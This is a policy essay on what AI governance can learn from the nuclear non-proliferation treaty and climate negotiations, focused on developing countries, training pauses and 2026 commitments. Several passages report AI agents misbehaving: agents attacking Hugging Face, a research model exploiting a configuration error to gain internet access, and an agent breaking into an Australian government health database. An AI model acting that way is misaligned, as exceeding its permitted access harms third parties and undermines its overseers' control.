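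Suppliers could make the agreement more attractive by no longer releasing strong open-weight models. If open-weight models then supplied only 3 units, joining would bring 7 more and the expected gain would rise to 6.3 + 4.8 = 11.1, so the state would join. There may be good safety reasons for such a limit, but to the state it would look as if suppliers had taken away something it had for free and were offering it back on conditions. Chinese developers would also have to agree, since they publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

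A small state with no AI industry would decide differently. If its forgone value is 1, it would lose only 2 in total by joining. Even with open-weight models available and little trust in either promise, it would expect to gain 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3, so it would join. Well over a hundred countries could therefore sign an AI agreement that still lacks the few developing countries whose restraint matters, as the NPT lacks India and Pakistan.

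The example also overstates the benefit of joining by counting all 6 units of safety. A country that stays out still benefits if the leading developers become more careful. If it would get 4 of the 6 units anyway, joining adds only 2, and p must be at least 0.74. This is why O'Keefe's plan to deny frontier chips and models to outsiders is so important to the agreement, and also why outsiders might resent that plan.

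Suppliers could make their promises of access more reliable without offering more access. After the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur reactors, India insisted on protection against another cutoff, and in the two countries' 2007 nuclear agreement the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve. Since 2019 the IAEA has also kept a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. AI suppliers could promise to give notice before cutting off access, except in emergencies, and let an international panel decide what counts as an emergency. They could also leave a sealed copy of a model on the recipient's own servers, which the recipient could open if the supplier cut off access.

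A sealed copy would conflict with another of O'Keefe's conditions, that a state should not be able to break the agreement and keep the benefits. A copy that kept working after a political quarrel would also keep working after the state had expelled the inspectors. Suppliers might accept this for a model a year or two old, which would be good enough for use in hospitals and tax offices. They would be much less likely to accept it for the newest model for finding software flaws, which India has been asking for.

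## What would the nuclear powers' promise to disarm correspond to in AI?

The closest counterpart would be for the United States and China to promise every other country that they will limit how far or how fast their companies develop more capable AI. Neither government has made such a promise. In 2026 a leading company paused some of its training and the two governments agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but no third country can enforce either step.

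Leaving this promise out would do more damage in AI than in nuclear policy. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, even if the great powers keep theirs. But an AI agreement that restrained only countries unable to build frontier models would hardly reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

### How Article VI got into the treaty

A UN General Assembly resolution that Ireland sponsored in 1961 envisaged a simple treaty under which nuclear states would not pass on their weapons and other states would not acquire any. The talks took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union had set up that year, according to a U.S. State Department history. Each Cold War bloc had five seats, and the other eight went to Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden.

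The two superpowers presented identical drafts of the non-proliferation treaty in August 1967. The Arms Control Association's *Unmet Promise* notes that the drafts mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the preamble. India and Sweden had wanted a "package deal" that tied non-proliferation to specific measures, including a ban on nuclear tests, an end to producing material for bombs and cuts in the two largest arsenals. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) recounts that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refused, saying that such demands would make a treaty impossible.

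In September 1967, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed the compromise of a duty to negotiate, without saying what the negotiations had to achieve. He openly called it an "imperfect obligation". Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the resulting treaty article to a fear among non-nuclear states of being frozen into "second class status". Sweden eventually accepted that nobody could oblige states to reach agreements and settled for tighter wording, but India did not accept the compromise.

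Rich allies of the United States had the same fear. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to get countries to sign on to "third-class nuclear status". Italy's delegate called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and asked for a more flexible steel one. Objections like these helped limit the NPT's initial term to 25 years. British officials, trying to persuade West Germany, said the regular review conferences would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones.

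Historians disagree about whether this amounted to a bargain. Sceptics say the superpowers made the treaty largely for their own purposes, and that people later described it as a grand exchange between nuclear haves and have-nots. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, argues that the negotiators had two separate worries, the spread of weapons to more countries and the superpowers' arms race. It says that treating disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful energy as three equal "pillars" hides the conflict between these worries, and that readers have to choose which one should guide their interpretation of the treaty.

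Harries takes a position in between. Too few states would have signed without some promise of disarmament, but those that did sign knew their own duties would not depend on it, because they valued a world with fewer nuclear powers for its own sake. This seems the best reading of the negotiations, since the superpowers explicitly rejected a treaty conditional on disarmament and most countries joined anyway. It also means that Article VI was a political concession that the nuclear powers could meet mostly with words.

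### Fewer warheads, weaker promises

The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968. The number rose to about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000. Defenders of the nuclear powers can point to a cut of more than 80 per cent from the peak, while critics can say that the arms race continued for 18 years after those powers promised to negotiate its end "at an early date".

Most of the cuts in nuclear arsenals came as the Cold War ended, under treaties between Washington and Moscow and through steps each took alone. Non-nuclear states benefited, but they were not parties to those treaties and had no say when the last one, New START, expired in February 2026.

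The non-nuclear states have complained from early on. At the second review conference, in 1980, most participants thought the nuclear powers had not done enough under Article VI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. The non-nuclear states had their best opportunity to press for more in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that non-aligned states wanted to bind the nuclear powers to a programme of future disarmament and that the two sides could not agree on a declaration. The parties still extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for a set of principles that included a goal of finishing a test-ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it.

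Harries calls the treaty's original time limit a pressure valve, and the indefinite extension removed that limit. A dissatisfied government can still leave the treaty, but leaving would alarm its neighbours more than it would alarm the nuclear powers.

In a July 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice unanimously held that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations "to a conclusion". The duty to conclude negotiations goes further than the usual reading of Article VI, but the opinion is not legally binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, tried to enforce the duty by suing Britain, India and Pakistan. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases without considering whether those countries had met the duty.

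The 2000 review conference adopted a list of practical steps and an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals. Indonesia, speaking for the non-aligned members, called the steps the highlight of the conference. Of the eleven conferences so far, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 agreed on a full final declaration. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy recalls the hall bursting into applause in 2010. The 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Ukraine.

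The latest review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and also failed. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts but did not put the last one to the conference. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the immediate obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a smaller decision on how to improve the reviews.

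Agreement on Iran would not have achieved much disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth draft had already dropped the urgency of disarmament, criticism of countries that modernise or expand their arsenals, and a reference to a successor to New START. It had also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states had feared in 1995 that the extension would let the nuclear powers do this. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear powers' intransigence for the lack of new commitments. The next review is due in 2031.

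Many of the dissatisfied states have made their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. Shivani Singh's *The Global South in a changing nuclear order* credits support from the Global South for the treaty's adoption. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads, though its supporters hope it will make the weapons harder to justify.

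She also finds that some of these governments have become quieter, and connects this to their suppliers. Russia provides half the uranium enrichment for South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station. In 2023, South Africa and Brazil abstained on parts of an IAEA resolution calling on Russia to return the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to Ukraine. A government that runs its hospitals on an American or Chinese AI model may become similarly reluctant to criticise the country that supplies the model.

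### Deleting models, slowing down or sharing control

Taken literally, disarmament in AI would mean giving up systems that already exist. Technicians can take a warhead apart, and rebuilding it requires scarce material. A model is a file, so its owner can delete it in seconds but can't easily prove that no copy remains. If the model is open-weight, people who have downloaded it still have their copies after the developer deletes its own.

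A deleted model also becomes easier to replace over time. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of efficiency gains, a developer could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power. A promise to give up models would therefore have to include limits on training new ones. It might be simpler for the leaders to give up some of their chips or data centres, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

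A promise to slow down resembles the part of Article VI about ending the arms race. Its effect on other countries depends heavily on its wording. Suppose a leading country's largest training run uses 25 units of compute and a follower's uses 1, and both have been growing fivefold a year, which puts the follower two years behind.

| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Leader's advantage |
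|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 625 | 25 | 25 times |
| Everyone slows to doubling each year | 100 | 4 | 25 times |
| Only the leader slows to doubling | 100 | 25 | 4 times |
| Nobody may exceed 25 units | 25 | 25 | None |

Slowing everyone equally sounds fair, but it preserves the leader's whole advantage. It also makes the follower wait longer. At one doubling a year, the follower needs

log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 years

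to reach the leader's present level, compared with two years if nobody slowed down. Mexico's complaint about second-class status would apply to such a rule almost word for word. A common ceiling avoids this, because the leader stops and the follower can catch up. But the leader has the least reason to accept a ceiling, and a follower that reaches it becomes another place where a serious accident could happen.

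The leaders could instead share control of frontier systems. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because the NPT was meant partly to prevent shared control. The superpowers could agree on the treaty only after the United States dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear force that several allies would have run together. Article I bans nuclear states from transferring control of their weapons to anyone. Letting more governments run a dangerous AI model could also spread the danger.

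Sharing a veto over large training runs is safer than sharing the model. For example, any run above a set size could require approval from an international board, with separate majorities among the leading countries and the rest, as on the committee that runs the ozone fund. Members could vote no without access to the model's parameters, but they would need to see safety tests and have some way to find out whether a company had started training without approval.

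### Who promised what in 2026

OpenAI paused training at least twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after strengthening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

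These pauses were costly precautions, but they were short. If the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles at the rate in the UN panel's report, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave that length only about 4 to 8 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified the repairs.

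Other governments had a direct interest in those repairs. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia could protest, but it had no right to inspect the company or stop it from training models.

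Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The harder promise, to develop AI more slowly, depended on competitors and governments that had not agreed to it.

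On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) describes it as voluntary and without legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Even a strict version would have been an agreement between American companies and their president, so Brazil or Kenya could not have invoked it.

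Trump has generally refused to slow AI down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on 23 September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". He was addressing the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

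His government was nonetheless talking to China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". Both statements commit the governments to "exchange views".

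Even the incident channel needs a lot of work before it can function. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The announcements don't require either government to tell Australia if an agent breaks into Australian computers.

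The two presidents went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement contains this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that AI must always remain under human control.

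Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or date. At a separate meeting on nuclear risks, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing them, which is less than Article VI has required since 1970.

| Step in 2026 | Who made the commitment | Who could object if it lapsed |
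|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | One company, on its own | Nobody with any formal right |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, in public |
| White House accord | Six companies and the US president | The president, without legal force |
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Each other |
| Human involvement in military operations | Trump and Xi, with no published text | Each other |

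None of these commitments gives the leaders a binding obligation to the rest of the world. The US-China talks could still benefit other countries, as the Soviet-American arms treaties did, but for now both governments intend to keep competing. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead and described new limits on China's access to advanced chips. This will look familiar to developing countries from the NPT, which also combines firm limits on what others can get with only talks about what the leaders do.

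### What developing countries have asked for

Most Southern governments have asked the leading countries to share AI and have said little about slowing it down. The G77 did not request a limit on frontier training in any of its speeches on the UN's Global Dialogue. In September 2026, several leaders demanded a stronger voice, which could lead to such a limit later, but their demand doesn't include one.

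Military AI is the main exception. Pakistan (2025) told the UN Disarmament Commission that the largest nuclear powers "shirk their disarmament obligations". In the same speech, it warned against an arms race in military AI and asked for "equitable access to peaceful AI uses". But Pakistan did not ask companies to stop training civilian models, either in that speech or in its defence minister's speech to the Security Council that September, although much of the risk of losing control of AI would arise from such training.

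The G77 may be silent for several reasons. A limit that starts with American companies might later apply to Indian ones. China, which the group also speaks for, would be one of the first countries to face it. Governments that want more computing power may also worry that rich countries would use safety as a reason to sell them less.

Developing countries also have less to bargain with than they did in the 1960s. The superpowers needed signatures from countries that might one day build a bomb, and India or Brazil could threaten not to sign. Hardly any developing country today can credibly threaten to build frontier AI. Those that host large data centres or supply minerals have some leverage, but so far they have mostly used it to attract investment.

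The NPT itself is also an unlikely place to raise the matter. IPCS (2025), an Indian think tank, reports that nuclear and non-nuclear states alike fear that adding new technologies to the treaty's agenda could derail nuclear disarmament. The 2026 drafts seem to support this, since references to human control over nuclear weapons appeared in the first draft but were gone by the fourth.

### Would restraint hurt the poor?

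Dismantling warheads doesn't deprive anyone of medicine or schooling, and the material can even be useful. From 1993 to 2013 the United States bought uranium from about 20,000 Russian warheads and used it as reactor fuel, which supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity. Slowing AI, however, could delay medicines, better harvests or good teaching software, and many of the people who need these most live in poor countries. A developing country might therefore reasonably prefer that those leading in AI develop it quickly and share it.

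The size of this cost matters. Suppose better medical AI would save 200,000 lives a year in poor countries, and a pause delays it by a year. If the worst catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40,000.

Many people who worry about AI would expect a well-designed pause to do far better than that. Others think the risk is negligible, or that a pause would increase it by giving the lead to a more careless developer. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the lives lost to delay, though real, are not necessarily a decisive reason against a pause.

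The delay may also do less harm than it seems, because the newest model is often not what a poor country lacks. A hospital without reliable internet, or one that has yet to adopt last year's model, loses little if next year's arrives late. A limit on specific dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, would do even less harm than a general slowdown, though medical researchers might lose some useful tools.

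Leading countries could also make up for part of the delay with the chips that a pause leaves idle. If a company stopped training on 100,000 chips for two weeks, it would free

100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million chip-hours,

worth $84 million at $2.50 an hour, or more than eight times what the climate technology centre receives in a year. Hospitals and universities in the South could use that time to run existing models. The company would probably rather sell it to paying customers, so its government would have to pay for the time or make sharing it a condition of the pause.

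## Do these comparisons make governments more or less willing to regulate catastrophic AI risk?

Nobody has measured whether comparing AI to climate or nuclear treaties changes a government's willingness to regulate catastrophic risk. Governments in the Global South generally talk more about access than safety, but they usually do so without naming either kind of treaty, so the comparisons are probably not the main reason. Several of the campaigners and writers who do name the treaties want stricter rules on AI.

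### Coal in Paris, medicines in Doha

The most developed prediction comes from Abungu and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the narratives developing countries adopt help shape treaties. They use "narrative" to mean a story about a problem that people promote to win a policy argument. They warned that if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their growth, they might support "less strenuous international rules". They might also enforce data protection loosely to attract AI companies, and keep labour law lax so that data labelling stays cheap. These choices would make dangerous AI easier to build.

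Abungu and colleagues infer this from two earlier negotiations. At the time of the 2015 Paris climate talks, India was the world's third-largest emitter and relied heavily on coal. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the conference that developing countries needed room to grow within whatever carbon the world could still emit. He said rich countries should make the deepest cuts because they bore historical responsibility and had the most room to cut. The final agreement restated CBDR, and Abungu and colleagues say there is "no doubt" that India's forcefulness made a big difference.

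In the other case, a 1994 agreement required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. By 2001, HIV/AIDS was killing large numbers of people in South Africa and other developing countries. That June, the African Group and 17 other developing countries asked the WTO to discuss how patents affected access to medicine. In November, WTO members meeting in Doha declared that governments should interpret the agreement in a way that supports public health. They also confirmed that each government could decide when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented product without the owner's consent. In 2003 they allowed countries with no drug factories of their own to import medicines made under these licences.

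Only the Paris case supports the warning about weaker rules. In Paris, India wanted looser limits on a harmful activity. In Doha, the African Group wanted the same medicines at a lower price, and nobody asked for less testing of them. A government that followed the African Group's example on AI would demand cheaper access to models and could consistently want strict safety rules for them.

Even Paris is ambiguous. CBDR had been in the climate convention since 1992, and the United States and China had already agreed on most of the softened wording in 2014, so India was partly defending something it already had. Compared with Kyoto, developing countries came out of Paris with more duties, because each now had to set a target. The principle may have weakened what each country owed while persuading more of them to join, and the second effect can be larger. If half the world's emissions fall by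 40 per cent, the total falls by 20 per cent. If 95 per cent of emissions fall by 25 per cent, the total falls by nearly 24. (The trade works less well for frontier AI, where a single badly run site may be enough for a disaster.)

The Doha declaration had other causes too. An Indian company, Cipla, had offered AIDS drugs for about $350 per patient a year, when the brand-name versions had cost more than $10,000. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, officials in the United States and Canada threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward to deny South Africa the same power. Abungu and colleagues do not try to separate the narrative's influence from that of events like these, and they have no way to do so.

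They also chose two successes. In October 2020 India and South Africa made nearly the same argument in the same organisation, asking it to waive intellectual property rules for Covid vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 100 countries supported the request, but the decision reached in June 2022 was much narrower and covered only vaccine patents. Abungu and colleagues say the Non-Aligned Movement "significantly democratized" the NPT through its review conferences, which seems generous now that three of these conferences in a row have failed.

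Developing countries have also argued for stricter rules on a new technology. In the 1990s most of them wanted tight international controls on genetically modified crops, which came largely from American companies. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 lets a country assess the risks of modified seeds before the first shipment and refuse them. Importing countries in the South favored a stricter version of the protocol, but Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which had farm exports to protect, sided with the United States and Canada against it.

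### What governments ticked

The UN's consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, which received 1,500 submissions, are a first test of the prediction. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Taken at face value, this fits the prediction.

The ranking is less precise than it sounds. Respondents could select up to four themes as their priorities for "urgent action", according to the question reproduced in the submission from the Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026). The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) answered the same question. Respondents were not asked to rank their choices, so the UN's ranking probably counts how many members of each group ticked each theme. A government could tick both capacity-building and safety.

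An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose 100 governments answered, 70 from developing countries and 30 from developed ones.

| | Capacity-building | Safety, if the South cares about it | Safety, if the South does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 developing countries | 65 | 55 | 15 |
| 30 developed countries | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| All 100 | 85 | 80 | 40 |

Capacity-building comes first in both versions, but the share of developing countries that want urgent action on safety is nearly four in five in one and about one in five in the other. IT-Online reports a combined result for all governments, which could reflect either version or something in between.

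The wording of the themes also matters. The United Nations defines the capacity-building theme partly as building skills and high-performance computing "in developing countries", so ticking it is a request for help from Malawi but closer to an offer of help from Norway. The safety theme, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covers a biased loan program as well as a model that could help someone make a weapon, so a respondent could tick it without thinking about catastrophic risk.

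Some people regard capacity-building as a safety measure in itself. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that no country can govern AI safely without trained regulators, judges, auditors and incident responders. Their focus is Asia and the Pacific, where they say officials are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that discussion of catastrophic risk has barely begun. If that is right, many governments have hardly considered limits on frontier AI, let alone rejected them, and a persuasive argument in either direction might still move them.

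Some campaigners in the South have combined the two priorities. In its submission, the GSA asks for agreed "red lines" that AI must not cross, and also for financing that could build on the proposed Global Fund on AI. It also called for CBDR in the July 2026 joint statement with the Global Digital Justice Forum. In its own submission to the United Nations, the Forum put CBDR first among the outcomes it wanted, as a "ground norm" for AI governance. It based this on solidarity and the lasting effects of extractivism on the South, reasons that do not depend on any view about catastrophe.

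Abungu and colleagues also predicted that excluding developing countries from AI talks would make them suspicious and leave any agreement with weak support. Developing countries were at least included in the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs found four areas of emerging convergence. The first, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that AI holds significant promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, with the proviso that countries weigh its risks and build capacity, "not access alone". The second was that divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Because governments were not asked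 to accept any binding rule, the meeting could not show whether feeling included makes them more willing to do so.

### New Delhi, then New York

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first of the major AI summits held in a developing country, which made it a good opportunity for Southern governments to use their narrative to reshape an international text on AI.

CircleID's *AI*, an essay by the public policy specialist James Görgen, describes a leaders' declaration whose seven pillars include trustworthiness and the democratisation of AI resources. Everything in the declaration is voluntary, and its concrete result on safety was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. On access, the declaration supports open-source AI "where appropriate" but, by Görgen's account, contains nothing on technology transfer or the compulsory licensing of models and never mentions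 the Global South or developing countries.

Görgen wanted binding rules for large technology companies, so he was looking for omissions, but his account still does not fit the prediction well. If developing countries had traded safety for growth, the text would be weak on safety and strong on access, but it is weak on both. The simplest explanation is that nearly 90 governments and organisations with very different interests had to be able to sign it.

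President Lula of Brazil was reluctant to sign the summit text because it left out the UN and multilateralism, and Brazil endorsed it only at the last minute. India joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica during the same summit. The two governments thus disagreed about who should govern AI before anyone discussed how strictly to govern it.

The host's choice of subject also affects what governments sign. In November 2023, Britain devoted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, to frontier risks. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration was not binding either, but it shows that these governments are willing to acknowledge the risk when the host puts it on the agenda.

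At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The increase from five mentions four years before has obvious causes unrelated to treaties. ChatGPT did not yet exist in September 2022, and by September 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

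Bangladesh's foreign minister said many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and "who is accountable when harm occurs". According to The Straits Times, the prime minister of Belize warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and displace workers, but expected well-governed AI to improve public services. These leaders wanted more international governance of AI, roughly the opposite of what Abungu and colleagues feared. None of those quoted asked for a limit on training frontier models, but a news report can quote only a few of 128 speeches.

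The story that AI is essential to development did feature that month, and two institutions in Washington were among those telling it. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund had estimated in July that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over ten years, in the right circumstances. Spread evenly, that comes to

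1.04^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.4 per cent a year.

Finance ministers have a strong reason to resist anything that might slow AI down if they accept the World Bank's numbers, but a much weaker one if they accept the IMF's. If the development narrative makes governments less careful, these numbers may matter more than any comparison with the Kyoto Protocol.

### Islands, oil exporters and their counterparts

The G77 has always contained governments that want opposite things in climate talks. In 1994 the Alliance of Small Island States, whose members include the Maldives, proposed that rich countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters resisted limits for decades and asked for help with the income they would lose if the world bought less oil.

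Small island states and Saudi Arabia both supported the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The island states used it to demand deep cuts from rich countries, while Saudi Arabia used it to argue that developing countries, including itself, should not have to make any. CBDR establishes who should act first but not how strict the limit should be, so a government that invokes it for AI could want a very strict limit or none at all.

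*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) divides developing countries into four types based on what they can do in AI and what they seem to want. It judges the first by their infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators, and the second by their strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. The last column below is an inference from these types and is not part of the report.

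| Type | Examples | Likely stake in a limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Little to lose, provided current models stay available |
| Rule-balancing | The Association of Southeast Asian Nations | Mixed, since some members host large data centres |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | The most to lose, in ambitions or investment |
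| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Almost nothing to lose |

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are the most likely to repeat the role oil exporters played in climate talks, this time as hosts of data centres. India is also among the most likely, for different reasons. The groups are coarse, since Brazil and India share a row in the table even though Brazil's reluctance in New Delhi suggests it wants quite different rules from India.

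A counterpart to the small island states is harder to find in AI governance. They became the moral voice of the climate talks because rising seas threaten Tuvalu far more than Saudi Arabia. A catastrophe in which people lost control of AI would be as bad for Saudi Arabia as for Tuvalu, so no group of countries has a special reason to lead. Small states would lose almost nothing by demanding a limit on AI, but they have few diplomats and many more immediate dangers. They will at least have a platform. According to the United Nations, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

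Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will form a bloc on AI soon. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They do not list catastrophic risk, and two of the four issues could make that risk harder to manage. For example, a government that depends on open models will dislike any rule that stops companies from releasing them.

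Many Southern governments do ask for firm limits on one kind of AI, autonomous weapons. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on them in February 2023, and West African states did the same in 2024. In November 2023, 164 countries, including Brazil, voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution on the dangers of these weapons. India was one of five against, and Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and China abstained. Apart from Brazil, this is close to the split in the table. The campaign for a treaty has relied mainly on humanitarian law, which produced the ban on landmines, and has made little use of CBDR or the NPT.

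Those weapons pose a different danger from a frontier model that escapes control, and hardly any of the governments that want to ban them are building them. Still, the episode suggests that a Southern government's attitude to limits on AI depends a good deal on what it would have to give up. Cai and Guan assume something similar when they treat capability as the main explanation and say that ideology operates within the limits it sets. If they are right, governments mostly use comparisons with older treaties to express positions they would have taken anyway.

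### How an effect would show

All of this evidence concerns what governments say they want. Measuring the effect of the comparisons would require observing the same government, or two very similar ones, with and without them. The closest available case is the G77, which mentioned CBDR in December 2025 but not in its speeches on the Global Dialogue before and after. It did not ask for a limit on frontier training on any of these occasions. That suggests the phrase made little difference, but this is a single group speaking at different kinds of meetings.

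Those who name a treaty tend to want strict rules, contrary to the fear that comparisons lead to lax ones. The Global South Alliance wants common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and red lines, and the Indian essayist who proposed an "inverse" NPT wants a cap on computing power. But they chose their own examples, and people who already want strict rules will look for a treaty that contains some, so the comparisons may not have shaped their views.

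The comparisons could plausibly push governments either way. A finance ministry that thinks of AI in climate terms may decide to do nothing until rich countries pay, a position the 1992 climate convention partly supports. It may also find a safety treaty easier to join if the text recognizes that other countries have greater obligations. The NPT reminds Indian officials of the nuclear supplies their country lost after 1974, while officials in countries that never wanted a bomb see in it that the spread of a dangerous technology can be slowed. If these effects are real, they could be large within each country but cancel out in an average across countries.

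An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could give officials from developing countries the same draft rule on frontier training, with a preamble that refers to CBDR for half of them and a neutral one for the rest, and ask whether their country should accept it. Suppose the reference to CBDR raises support from 50 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that at the usual level of significance, each half would need about

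(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 officials.

There are too few governments to test this on them directly. Splitting the 193 UN members into two groups would probably reveal only a difference of around 20 percentage points or more. But 768 officials is a manageable number, and Abungu and colleagues have already proposed conferences to teach decision-makers from the South about the risks of advanced AI. The organisers could vary the preamble between conferences, include a version that refers to the NPT, and check a year later what those officials' governments said in negotiations over a real text.
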